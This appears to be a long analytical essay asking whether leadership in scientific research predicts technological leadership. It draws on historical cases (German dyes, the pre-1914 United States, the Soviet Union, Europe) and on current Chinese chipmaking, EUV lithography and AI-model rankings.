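Germany's advantage was its chemists. It had overtaken France as the leading country in chemistry in the 1830s, about 25 years before Perkin's discovery. Its universities taught students by having them do original research, and they trained more chemists than they could employ, so many went into business. Between 1857 and 1914, 116 firms entered the dye industry in Germany, 47 in Britain and 35 in the United States. Most firms failed in every country, including 91 of the 116 in Germany, but Germany had so many entrants that it still ended up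 with Bayer, BASF and Hoechst.

France had too few chemists to recover when Théophile-Jules Pelouze, its most influential teacher of industrial organic chemistry, died in 1867. Nobody took over his teaching laboratory, and the supply of chemists who could start a dye firm nearly ended. Germany had about 30 university departments of organic chemistry, so it could have withstood the loss of one. Hofmann left Britain in 1865 and returned to Germany to run a large new laboratory in Berlin, and became the most important consultant to the dye company AGFA.

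Industry also influenced science. German firms began by copying foreign dyes, but by the mid-1870s they were inventing their own, and after 1877 the larger ones set up research laboratories. They needed graduates, so they lobbied for universities. Henry Böttinger, a director of Bayer, sat in the Prussian parliament and worked closely with the official who ran Prussia's universities. At the end of the century, Prussia spent £476,000 a year on its universities, while the British government spent £26,000. British firms hired few graduates, which gave British universities little reason to train more. In a 1902 survey of the British chemical industry, only 59 of 502 chemists were graduates.

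This is the best historical case for the link between research and technology. Germany took the lead in research first and in industry within about 40 years, despite having less coal and a smaller textile industry than Britain. A count of famous discoveries might still have missed Germany's research lead, because Britain had scientists as eminent as Michael Faraday and Humphry Davy, but they did not train large schools of successors as the Germans did.

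Patent law also helped Germany. The country had no effective patent protection before 1877, so its firms could copy foreign dyes freely. In France, a court gave one company a master patent on synthetic dyes, and the police closed many of its rivals. At least seven moved production to Switzerland, which had no patent law. We cannot tell from one industry's history how much of the German lead came from chemistry and how much from law.

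### The United States before 1914

Germany led the United States in scientific research in 1880, but the United States led in manufacturing by 1913. According to Murmann, no American university offered graduate training in science or engineering in 1850, and about 10,000 Americans went to Germany for it during the nineteenth century. Germans won 14 of the Nobel prizes in science for the years 1901 to 1914, and Americans won two. Paul Bairoch (1982), in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980*, estimated that the United States produced about 32 percent of the world's manufactures in 1913, compared with about 15 percent for Germany and 14 percent for Britain.

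Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the United States pulled ahead by using new technology more widely. According to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews of his book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), he credits American firms with spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. He also argues that although Germans made the breakthroughs in chemicals, American companies gained more by applying basic chemical processes across the economy.

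The United States also had more people than Germany and a great deal of land, coal and oil, so it would probably have become the largest manufacturer even if new technologies had spread through its economy at only an average rate.

Weak science did hold the United States back in dye-making, the industry that relied on science most. American universities awarded 107 doctorates in chemistry in 1914, up from 28 in 1890, but virtually none were in synthetic organic chemistry, the field that dye-makers needed. One American firm that did not know how to make colours advertised for instructions in English and German trade papers. The English replies were useless, and the German authorities arrested the publisher who had printed the advertisement. A country can evidently lead in manufacturing overall without leading in science, and still do badly in the industries closest to science. This fits Laursen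 and Salter's finding that scientific strength mattered in some industries and not in others.

### The Soviet Union

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute essay that restates Ding's argument, reports that by 1970 the country spent a larger share of its national output on R&D than any other, and that it trained about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. American officials and scholars expected it to become a technological giant, but its productivity growth slowed, and by the 1970s the forecasts were clearly wrong.

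In a comparison of several countries across nine areas of technology, the Soviet Union ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them throughout its economy. The Central Intelligence Agency concluded in 1969 that average Soviet technology was worse than that in the United States and Western Europe in every major branch of industry.

The gap is clearest in steel. In the older method, workers poured molten steel into moulds to make ingots, then reheated the ingots and rolled them into slabs. Continuous casting turns molten steel directly into slabs, which saves energy and wastes less metal. Soviet steelmakers adopted it before the Japanese did, but in 1980 they used it for only 10.7 percent of their steel, while Japanese steelmakers used it for 59 percent.

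One common explanation is that Soviet managers had to meet output targets, and shutting down a mill to install new equipment put those targets at risk. They also had no competitors to fear. If that is right, the Soviet record is a weak guide to China, where companies compete fiercely and often go bankrupt.

The Soviet case also differs from ASPI's forecasts. Ding's evidence of Soviet strength is spending, PhDs and first inventions, with little on influential papers. The United States would probably have led a count of highly cited papers in most fields at the time. The Soviet Union is therefore better evidence against forecasting from research spending than against forecasting from research leadership.

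### The European paradox

In 1995 the European Commission popularised the term "European paradox" for the belief that Europe was excellent at science but poor at turning it into products. If the belief is correct, Europe would be a modern example of a research leader that did not lead in technology.

Dosi, Llerena and Sylos Labini (2006), in *The relationships between science, technologies and their industrial exploitation*, replied that Europe's top science was weaker than believers in the paradox assumed. Figures from David King (2004), in *The scientific impact of nations*, support this. Between 1997 and 2001, scientists in the 15 countries of the European Union wrote about 37 percent of the world's papers, slightly more than the American 35 percent, from a population about a third larger. But American scientists wrote or co-wrote about 63 percent of the most cited 1 percent of papers,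 compared with about 37 percent for the Europeans. Joint papers count in full for both.

Dosi and his colleagues found that European industry was weak in its own right. They argued that there was no "European paradox", because Europe trailed in both top science and industry. It led in research only if one counted all papers rather than the best ones. On this account, the case supports the link between research and technology, or at least doesn't count against it.

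The paradox may describe Europe better now than when the European Commission named it. By ITIF's count, the European Union had roughly matched the United States in top-journal papers by 2022, mainly because the American share had fallen. European companies have not caught up in software or AI, but it is too early to say that Europe has failed to use its stronger position in research.

### Innovation capacity and diffusion capacity

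In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) draws a general theory from the American and Soviet cases. He distinguishes a country's capacity to introduce new technologies (innovation) from its capacity to spread them through its own economy (diffusion). He argues that when the two differ widely, a forecast based on innovation alone will be wrong about long-run growth. The Soviet Union had strong innovation but weak diffusion, which he calls a "diffusion deficit", while the United States before 1914 had weak innovation but strong diffusion.

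The theory centres on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses in most industries, and become more valuable as people invent other things to go with them. A country gets little from them until thousands of ordinary firms have reorganised their work around them. In *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the South China Morning Post, Ding points out that electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo. Such delays give other countries time to copy the invention, so the winner is the country with the most engineers able to adapt it. Ding therefore emphasises ordinary technical education.

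*Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo 2025) says that the advanced economies all competed for the breakthroughs of past industrial revolutions, and that what separated them was how widely they spread the results. Kuo applies this to Britain in the age of steam, the United States before 1914, and the American lead over Japan in the 1990s, when Japan was strong in consumer electronics but American firms computerised more thoroughly.

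Ding (2023) also cites statistics to support his argument in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testimony to a US congressional commission. One is an estimate that 93 percent of productivity gains in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad, which is consistent with the low retention rates that Martin reports. Ding also cites a study in which measures of how widely information about new products and processes spread tracked later productivity better than R&D spending and patenting did.

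### How Ding rates China

Ding used the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, which the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, compiles from dozens of indicators. He classed some as measures of innovation capacity, such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the R&D spending of its top three companies, and others as measures of diffusion capacity, such as the links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings on the indicators in each group.

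| | Average rank, innovation capacity | Average rank, diffusion capacity | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China is almost level with the United States on innovation capacity but about 20 places behind on diffusion capacity, according to Ding. It ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. Ding concludes that China is far from being a science and technology superpower.

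The result depends on which indicators Ding counted as innovation and which as diffusion. Some of the gap may arise because the innovation indicators favour large countries. A country with 1.4 billion people can easily have three excellent universities and three companies with huge research budgets, even if most of its universities and companies are mediocre. Size gives no such advantage on measures of how common something is across the economy. Any very large country should therefore look better on Ding's innovation measures than on his diffusion measures, and the United States does. If size explains the 15 places that the United States loses, it might explain about as many of China's, leaving about 18 unexplained.

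Income probably explains some of the rest. Businesses in rich countries use more software and keep better digital records, and China in 2020 was a middle-income country. A fair test of Ding's ranks therefore has to allow for income, as a test of research shares does. One could split an early edition of the index in the same way and check whether, among countries of similar income, diffusion ranks predicted growth over the next decade better than innovation ranks did.

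Some of the evidence is also old or indirect. The ranking of 83rd comes from a 2017 report, though the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay still quoted it in 2024. Ding measured the supply of ordinary AI engineers by counting universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. He found 159 in the United States and 29 in China in 2020–2021. The count measures breadth, as he intended, but a university can train competent engineers even if none of its researchers publish at such conferences.

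### Are a few cases enough?

The cases show that a country can lead in science or invention without leading in industry, and the reverse, so research leadership does not guarantee technological leadership. The cases are too few to show how often countries lead in one but not the other, or how much of the outcome is due to diffusion. Countries differ in population, resources, politics and war, and with only three industrial revolutions to compare, researchers cannot control for all of these differences.

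In a review of Ding's book, Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers have made progress on this, for example by counting how many different kinds of patents use a technology's vocabulary. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed the book, would like him to specify which institutions are good at spreading technology before looking at which countries succeeded. They find the Japanese case valuable because the rival theory wrongly predicted that Japan, which dominated several leading industries, would overtake the United States.

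David Kang's simpler explanation for Japan is that it had too few people. Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, since its GDP reached 71 percent of the American figure in the early 1990s and its income per head about 85 percent. But with about half the American population, Japan would have needed twice the American income per head to match the United States in total output, which was unlikely however well it spread computers. Kang also notes that China, with four times as many people, could match American output with a quarter of the income per head. Ding thinks measures of power should combine economic size and efficiency, and on those measures China has further to go than Japan did at its peak.

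Ding's book also compares computerisation across a larger group of countries. The comparison is useful for testing whether software-engineering education helps to spread computers, but less useful for testing whether their spread makes a country powerful.

### Has China overtaken the finding?

Chinese businesses now use industrial robots widely, though Ding listed them in 2023 among the technologies those businesses had been slow to adopt. The International Federation of Robotics counted 470 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in China in 2023, more than in Germany (429) or the United States (295). In 2024 China installed 295,000 robots, 54 percent of the world total. Electric vehicles have spread even faster. They made up almost half of new car sales in China in 2024 and about a tenth in the United States, according to the International Energy Agency.

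Local governments are helping. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH, a robot maker, to bring it into the supply chains of local carmakers, according to D3, a research institute at Harvard.

Ding can reply that an electric car is a single product, while his theory is about technologies that change most industries. He already accepted that China was good at spreading high-speed rail and mobile payments, but treated them as exceptions. There are now enough exceptions to cast doubt on the idea that China is generally bad at diffusion. But China still seems strong in hardware and consumer services and weak in the software that ordinary businesses use.

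AI is the most important test, because Ding regards it as the next general-purpose technology. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the same commission that heard Ding's testimony, reports that Chinese laboratories publish most of their models openly and charge far less than foreign competitors. Developers have built more than 100,000 new versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This is impressive diffusion, but the total covers versions made worldwide, including any that an American company makes for its own use, even though those add to American productivity.

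The evidence on how widely China uses AI is mixed. In December 2025, 602 million people in China used generative AI, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to China Innovation Watch (2026). That was 42.8 percent of the population, compared with 54.6 percent in the United States. The newsletter also quotes an estimate that the share of industrial companies using AI rose from 9.6 to 47.5 percent in one year. A rise that fast more plausibly reflects a change in what companies report than in how their factories work. The government wants 70 percent AI penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), which gives companies a reason to report using AI.

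The spread of the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025 shows how misleading such reports can be. A Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" it by early March. Most had bought a server with the model already installed. When the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone asked suppliers about repeat orders, it found only one, from a research institute for two servers. Daily enquiries fell from hundreds to little more than ten. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter, attributes the weak demand to buyers who wanted to say they had adopted DeepSeek, the difficulty of combining it with their own data, and a Chinese reluctance to pay for software.

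The failure of one product in 2025 is good evidence against using the number of announcements to measure how widely AI has spread in China, but it is too little evidence to predict how well China will spread AI over the next two decades.

Ding still held this view in June 2026, when he told the bank UBS that it would be "very surprising" for China to lead in spreading AI through its economy. He pointed to low use of cloud computing, poor digitisation of business records, and companies that are less willing than American ones to pay for AI. He said that he would give less weight to surveys of AI use, and prefers to look at job advertisements and at how much text companies process with AI models. He worries most about American policy, especially limits on foreign students and cuts to higher education, because he credits much of the American victory over Japan to the ability to hire software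 engineers from around the world.

Guo and Xu (2026) reach the same forecast in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, but they blame weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices, which leave Chinese firms with less reason to invest. By contrast, a researcher interviewed by the Harvard Kennedy School argues that a lead in language models does not automatically bring a lead in using AI in the physical world. If most of the gains from AI come through factories and robots, China's record there would matter more than its weakness in office software.

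### What the theory does not cover

Ding limits his claim to economic growth. He told the commission that measures of innovation may rightly take priority in assessing prestige, control of global supply chains or military power. But he adds that armed forces also differ in how well they spread new systems through their ranks.

A country can hold a chokepoint through a single company, even if most of its other firms are slow to adopt new technology. Diffusion capacity, or how well a country spreads new technology through its economy, might therefore predict which country will be richer in 2050 without predicting which one can cut off the other's supplies.

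## Why has leading in chip research not meant leading in chips?

China publishes more research on chips than any other country, but its best factories are several years behind those in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. It still relies on foreign machines to make its better chips, and since 2019 export controls have kept it from buying the most advanced ones, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

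### Who publishes chip research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project, found about 475,000 papers on chip design and fabrication from 2018 to 2023. Researchers in China worked on 34 percent of them, and researchers in the United States on 15 percent. Among the most cited tenth of each year's papers, the Chinese share was 50 percent and the American share 22 percent, according to ETO's *The state of global chip research*. A paper with authors in more than one country counts in full for each. ETO leaves out papers without an English title or abstract, so the true Chinese share of all papers is probably higher.

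South Korea and Germany ranked a distant third and fourth in most-cited papers. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to the two companies that are hardest to replace, were not in the top four.

NCSES, which defines the field differently, credits China with 44 percent of the more than 100,000 semiconductor papers published in 2024. Its *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026) also reports that 53 percent of American papers had a foreign co-author, compared with 17 percent of Chinese ones. Even so, Chinese and American researchers wrote nearly 27,000 papers together between 2002 and 2024, almost three times as many as any other pair of countries.

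China's share is higher still in some specialities. It produced 51.7 percent of the highly cited papers on wide and ultrawide bandgap semiconductors in 2021–2025, according to ASPI figures reported by The Strategist. These materials, such as silicon carbide and gallium nitride, withstand higher voltages and temperatures than silicon. Manufacturers use them in fast chargers and electric cars, but not in the processors that run phones and AI.

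### Who makes the chips

Most companies that design advanced chips do not make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and its closest Chinese rival is Huawei. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to have 1.5 million AI chips made in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are also weaker, their combined computing power would be less than 4 percent of that of Nvidia's chips.

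Nvidia pays TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make its chips. TSMC took 72.5 percent of the world's revenue from making chips for other firms in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung took 5.9 percent and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, 5.4 percent. These figures include older and simpler chips, which make up much of SMIC's business.

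Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), although the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. A smaller number means more transistors fit into the same area. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), and TSMC earned its first 2 nm revenue soon afterwards. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, is an improved version of its 7 nm process, a generation that TSMC began producing in 2018.

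How far behind SMIC is depends on the comparison. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on taking apart a Huawei phone processor, found that SMIC's N+3 process falls well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. But Tom's Hardware relays an estimate that N+3 packs in 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that uses ASML's most advanced type of machine. That is impressive engineering, but it is about half the 224 million that Epoch AI gives for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's next generation of chips.

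China is closer to the frontier in memory. CXMT is its largest maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan (about $17.8 billion), seven times as much as a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, in the state-run Global Times. Its output grew by much less than its revenue because a shortage had driven up prices. CXMT began mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September, according to Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum*, in the same newspaper. But AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips, and Epoch AI puts Chinese makers two generations behind in it.

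Chipmaking machines come mainly from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. ASML, which is Dutch, was the largest toolmaker in 2025, with revenue of $27.5 billion, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. Next came Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, all American except Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese. The United States leads in designing the most powerful chips, Taiwan leads in making them, and the Netherlands controls a machine that nobody else can supply.

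### From a paper to a working chip

Much of the research that matters most to chipmakers never becomes a paper. ETO warns that a lot of the work in this field happens inside companies and is missing from its count. A university group that builds a better transistor will publish it, but a manufacturer that finds a better way to clean a wafer, the disc of silicon on which it makes its chips, has good reason to keep the method secret. China's lead is therefore in research by universities and state institutes. We can infer little from it about research inside companies, where TSMC, with revenue of $122 billion in 2025, can afford far more than SMIC, which had $8 billion in 2024.

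The published research also tends not to address the problems that limit Chinese factories today. Several of the ten most cited papers in ETO's count are about two-dimensional materials such as graphene, which are one or a few atoms thick. These may one day replace silicon in the smallest transistors, but no company makes processors from them in volume. A paper on them can gather thousands of citations from physicists and chemists without helping SMIC make a 5 nm chip.

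When a company does know how to make a chip, it still has to make it cheaply, and that depends on yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random on the wafer, a standard approximation is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where Y is the yield, D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip in square centimetres. The table compares a mature process that has 0.1 defects per square centimetre with a new one that has 0.5. These defect rates are illustrative, since chipmakers keep the real ones secret.

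| Area of chip | Yield, mature process | Yield, new process |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² (a typical phone processor) | 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 400 mm² | 67 percent | 14 percent |
| 665 mm² | 51 percent | 4 percent |

A weak process can therefore be good enough for phone chips but ruinous for AI chips, which are much larger. Makers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged part, so actual losses are smaller than the table suggests. Huawei seems to have worked around the problem by using smaller pieces of silicon. Its main AI chip of 2025 used two pieces of about 665 mm² each, many of which TSMC had reportedly made. For the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced the size to about 400 mm². TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted in March that N+3 would not be viable for such chips because yields would be too low. Huawei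 went ahead with N+3 anyway, but has not shown that it can do so at a reasonable cost.

Yield improves with practice. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and when chips fail, engineers have to work out which step caused the failure. They learn to do this by running wafers in large numbers, and much of what they learn is tacit. In a 2021 survey by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seven industry experts rated people with technical know-how as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. They thought it mattered about as much as investment, blueprints and access to equipment for inspection combined. The panel was small, but SMIC's history fits its opinion. Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, brought engineers with him to SMIC and turned it into a serious competitor.

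### Japan and Taiwan

Two earlier challengers became leaders in chips without first leading in the science. American companies invented DRAM memory chips and at first made nearly all of them. Intel released the first commercially successful version in 1970. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's DRAM, although the physics and chemistry behind it were still mainly American. Intel left the business in 1985.

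Japanese firms won on manufacturing. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard, a large American buyer of chips, reported that in its tests of memory chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers, even the best American supplier's chips failed several times as often as the Japanese ones. Research also contributed to Japan's success. From 1976 to 1980 the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint programme on very-large-scale integration, the packing of ever more transistors onto a chip. The programme focused on production problems, such as printing finer patterns and growing better silicon crystals. Results like these seldom become highly cited papers, which fits Japan's weak showing in citation counts.

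Japan then lost its lead to South Korea, which had an even weaker scientific reputation. Samsung licensed a memory chip design from the American company Micron in 1983 and was the world's largest DRAM maker within about ten years.

Taiwan also started with a licence. In 1976 a government research institute bought an already outdated chipmaking process from RCA, an American electronics company, and sent several dozen engineers to train in RCA's plants. The institute opened a pilot factory the following year and soon had a higher yield (the share of chips that work) than RCA. TSMC grew out of this work in 1987, with money and technology from the Dutch company Philips. Its founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. TSMC made only chips that other companies had designed, so customers did not have to fear that it would compete with them. Their orders gave it a lot of practice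 with many different products.

TSMC took about three decades to overtake Intel, so relying on research done elsewhere did not bring quick success. Taiwan also needed trained engineers who could absorb what RCA taught them. Still, its record shows that a country can enter a science-based industry by buying the technology, if someone is willing to sell it. China now finds that condition the hardest to meet.

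### EUV: from American laboratories to ASML

The machines that China cannot buy use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Chipmakers print circuits by lithography, in which light transfers the pattern from a mask to a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light used in advanced machines of the previous generation. To produce EUV light, ASML's machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin, turning them into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

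A chipmaker without EUV can still make advanced chips with DUV by printing a single layer in several passes. SMIC used this method, called multipatterning, to reach 7 nm. Each extra pass takes time and adds another chance of a defect.

Researchers in Japan and the United States first showed in the 1980s that EUV lithography might work. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which paid three US national laboratories to develop it. ASML joined in 1999. Two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, one of the last American makers of lithography machines, and spent the next two decades turning the research into a product. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* dates ASML's demonstration machines to 2006–2008 and the first commercial use of its production machines to 2019, twenty-two years after the consortium was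 founded.

Those years went mainly into engineering and financing. ASML tried xenon as the source of the plasma before it settled on tin. TSMC, Intel and Samsung bought shares in ASML to keep the work going, and TSMC tested the machines in its own factories. A TSMC director described TSMC and ASML as "one team". The Japanese firms Canon and Nikon, which had been strong in earlier lithography, never produced a commercial EUV machine.

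American research gave the United States some influence over the EUV industry, though not an EUV industry of its own. In 2013 the Dutch company ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company that supplied its light sources, so its machines contain a good deal of American technology. In 2019 the US government was able to press the Netherlands to block the first sale of an EUV machine to China.

### China's own machines

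Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. The mirrors come from a subsidiary of the German company Zeiss that ASML partly owns and that works only for ASML. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers to sell EUV parts to anyone else. TrendForce (2025) argues that this supply chain and ASML's data from three decades of production are harder to copy than the machine itself.

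China is trying to build its own EUV machines. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that a government project with former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 that fills nearly an entire factory floor. The prototype produces EUV light but had not made a working chip at the time of the report. The project used second-hand parts and parts taken from older ASML machines, so even a successful prototype would not show that China can build the machines on its own.

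In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled a separate light source and said 90 percent of its components were Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives its output as 15 watts. ASML's production machines run at 250 watts or more. Since a wafer needs a fixed dose of light, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long as a 250-watt one to expose it. The start-up expects to reach the market in three to five years.

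Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, is sceptical of China's reported EUV progress. He told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China made a similar stir a few years ago over a DUV machine that, as far as he knows, no factory uses in mass production. He thinks the announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. A colleague at Seoul National University added that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. These motives could make announcements, or papers, a less reliable sign of what is coming.

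DUV is further along. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has started producing immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. China plans to make five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*.

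Forecasts for both kinds of machine vary, partly because the forecasters have different milestones in mind.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | Immersion DUV machines in high-volume production | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project | Chinese DUV machines in large-scale commercial use at 7 nm | 2032–2038 |
| Langdao Silex | Its EUV light source on the market | 2029–2031 |
| UBS | Chinese EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
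| AI Futures Project | Chinese EUV machines in large-scale commercial use at 5 nm | 2037–2044 |

TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports UBS's view that China is roughly where ASML was in 2004. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses ASML's history to estimate when China could produce chips with EUV. It took 23 years to get from the founding of EUV LLC in 1997 to TSMC's first 5 nm production with EUV in 2020. The same interval gives 2038 if counted from 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, or 2044 if counted from 2021, when the effort became serious. Matching China's 2025 prototype to ASML's demonstration machines gives 2037 to 2039.

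This method relies on a single company's experience, as AI Futures Project acknowledges. China can skip dead ends such as xenon, hire ASML's former staff, spend state money without waiting for customers, and use AI to help with engineering. But it also has weaker suppliers and less experienced chipmakers. The late 2030s look like a reasonable central guess for Chinese EUV, but a date around 2032 would not be very surprising, particularly if AI speeds up engineering as much as it has sped up mathematics and programming.

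Factory use will be more useful evidence of China's progress in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. One Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that the country's lithography machines had been checked by academics rather than engineers and were "only theoretically usable". AI Futures Project suggests watching how many domestic machines the chipmaker SMIC installs and paying little attention to reports of breakthroughs.

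### Could the research lead pay off later?

People who treat research leadership as a forecast can reasonably reply that it is too early to judge. ASPI's figures show China moving ahead in chip design and fabrication research only in the 2020s. EUV took more than two decades to get from a research consortium to a factory, so nobody should expect papers from 2021 to have changed the industry by 2026. An ETO analyst quoted in Semafor's *China catching up to US on chip science, report finds* (2025) made this argument, saying that the paper counts do not necessarily put China ahead in chips now but are "showing us where things are headed".

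The reply is fair, so for now the test has to be the older American lead. A forecast of American leadership based on chip research in the early 2000s would have been most accurate about design, which needs no factory. It would also have been right about several kinds of chipmaking machine, but wrong about manufacturing, where Taiwan took the lead, and lithography, where the Netherlands did.

China's research may also matter more if chips move to a new kind of device, because SMIC's weakness in making silicon transistors smaller could then be less important. In 2025 engineers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Nature* that they had built a working processor from molybdenum disulfide, a two-dimensional material. It had 5,900 transistors, about as many as a processor of the mid-1970s, while the largest silicon chips have many billions. The processor is a long way from a product, but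 China leads in this kind of research.

Silicon carbide is a better example for the optimists because it is already on the market. Chinese companies expanded production of silicon carbide wafers so fast that prices collapsed, and Wolfspeed, the American company that had long led the market, filed for bankruptcy in 2025. China's research leadership has coincided with industrial success here, but its huge electric-car industry, which buys the chips, and its readiness to build factories ahead of demand probably explain as much of that success as its research does.

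Stacking circuits in layers may be another way around the problem. Huawei plans to do this and aims to match the performance of 1.4 nm chips by 2031 without the machines such chips normally need, according to Caixin Global (2026). But Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip with stacked circuits in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to start stacking chips that TSMC will make on a much denser process. If both companies keep to their plans, stacking will help Huawei but won't close the gap.

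A new material would not remove the established companies' advantages either. TSMC, Samsung and Intel also study two-dimensional materials, and whoever makes chips from them will still have to print fine patterns and raise the yield, both of which Chinese factories find hard.

### What export controls do to the test

Export controls make chips a poor test of whether leadership in research predicts leadership in technology. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and later controls restricted sales of advanced DUV machines, high-bandwidth memory and other equipment. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, but it can no longer buy the best ones, and the US Congress is debating a bill that could stop sales of the rest. Some 15 Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity, which is now a more immediate constraint than their ability to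 design chips, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Epoch AI thinks memory is the tighter limit on Huawei. Either way, the shortage is in manufacturing, where the controls apply.

The controls probably also increase Chinese research. A company that can buy a good machine from ASML has little reason to pay for research on a worse one until the controls block the purchase. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher at the Leiden Asia Center in the Netherlands, told Sterling that the controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography". Before 2022, American companies supplied about half of the equipment used by YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, which phones and computers use for storage. It is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce.

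A statistical test that ignored the controls would therefore underestimate the effect of research on chip production. Suppose that, without controls, every extra 10 points of research share would add 4 points to a country's chip production ten years later. A country that raised its research share by 20 points would then gain 8 points. If controls prompted some of its research but also cut its production by 8 points, the data would show a large rise in papers and no rise in chips. The researcher would conclude that research has no effect, when it had added the full 8 points and the controls had cancelled them.

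Export controls cannot explain the whole gap. SMIC began 14 nm production in 2019, about four years after TSMC reached the same stage and before the most serious restrictions arrived. China's share of papers was also rising well before then, so the controls are at most one reason for its research lead.

If the export controls were lifted, Chinese companies would probably buy ASML's machines again and make more and better chips. But China would also depend more on a foreign supplier and have less reason to develop its own machines. The controls may therefore delay Chinese leadership in chip production while making it more likely that China will one day control its own inputs.

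A cleaner test would use chips that do not need the restricted machines, such as silicon carbide power chips, older types of silicon chips and ordinary memory. If China's research lead matters as much as ASPI supposes, Chinese companies should do better in these products than the country's size and spending would predict, and best in those where its research lead came earliest. Nobody has yet published that comparison. It would separate the effect of research from that of the embargo, though imperfectly, because Washington chose to restrict the products in which China was already weakest.

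## Does leading in AI research explain who has the strongest AI?

China leads in published AI research, but the strongest AI models available to the public are American. The best Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind, depending on who measures the gap and how. They are also the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Papers and models

According to The Strategist, the March 2026 update that put China ahead in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, also raised the number of AI technologies rated at high risk of a Chinese monopoly from two to four, adding machine learning and advanced data analytics. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index attributes 41 percent of the top AI papers to China, according to Caixin Global (2026), but lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China.

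Every model that has topped the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 is American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, according to Epoch AI, which compiles the index from many tests.

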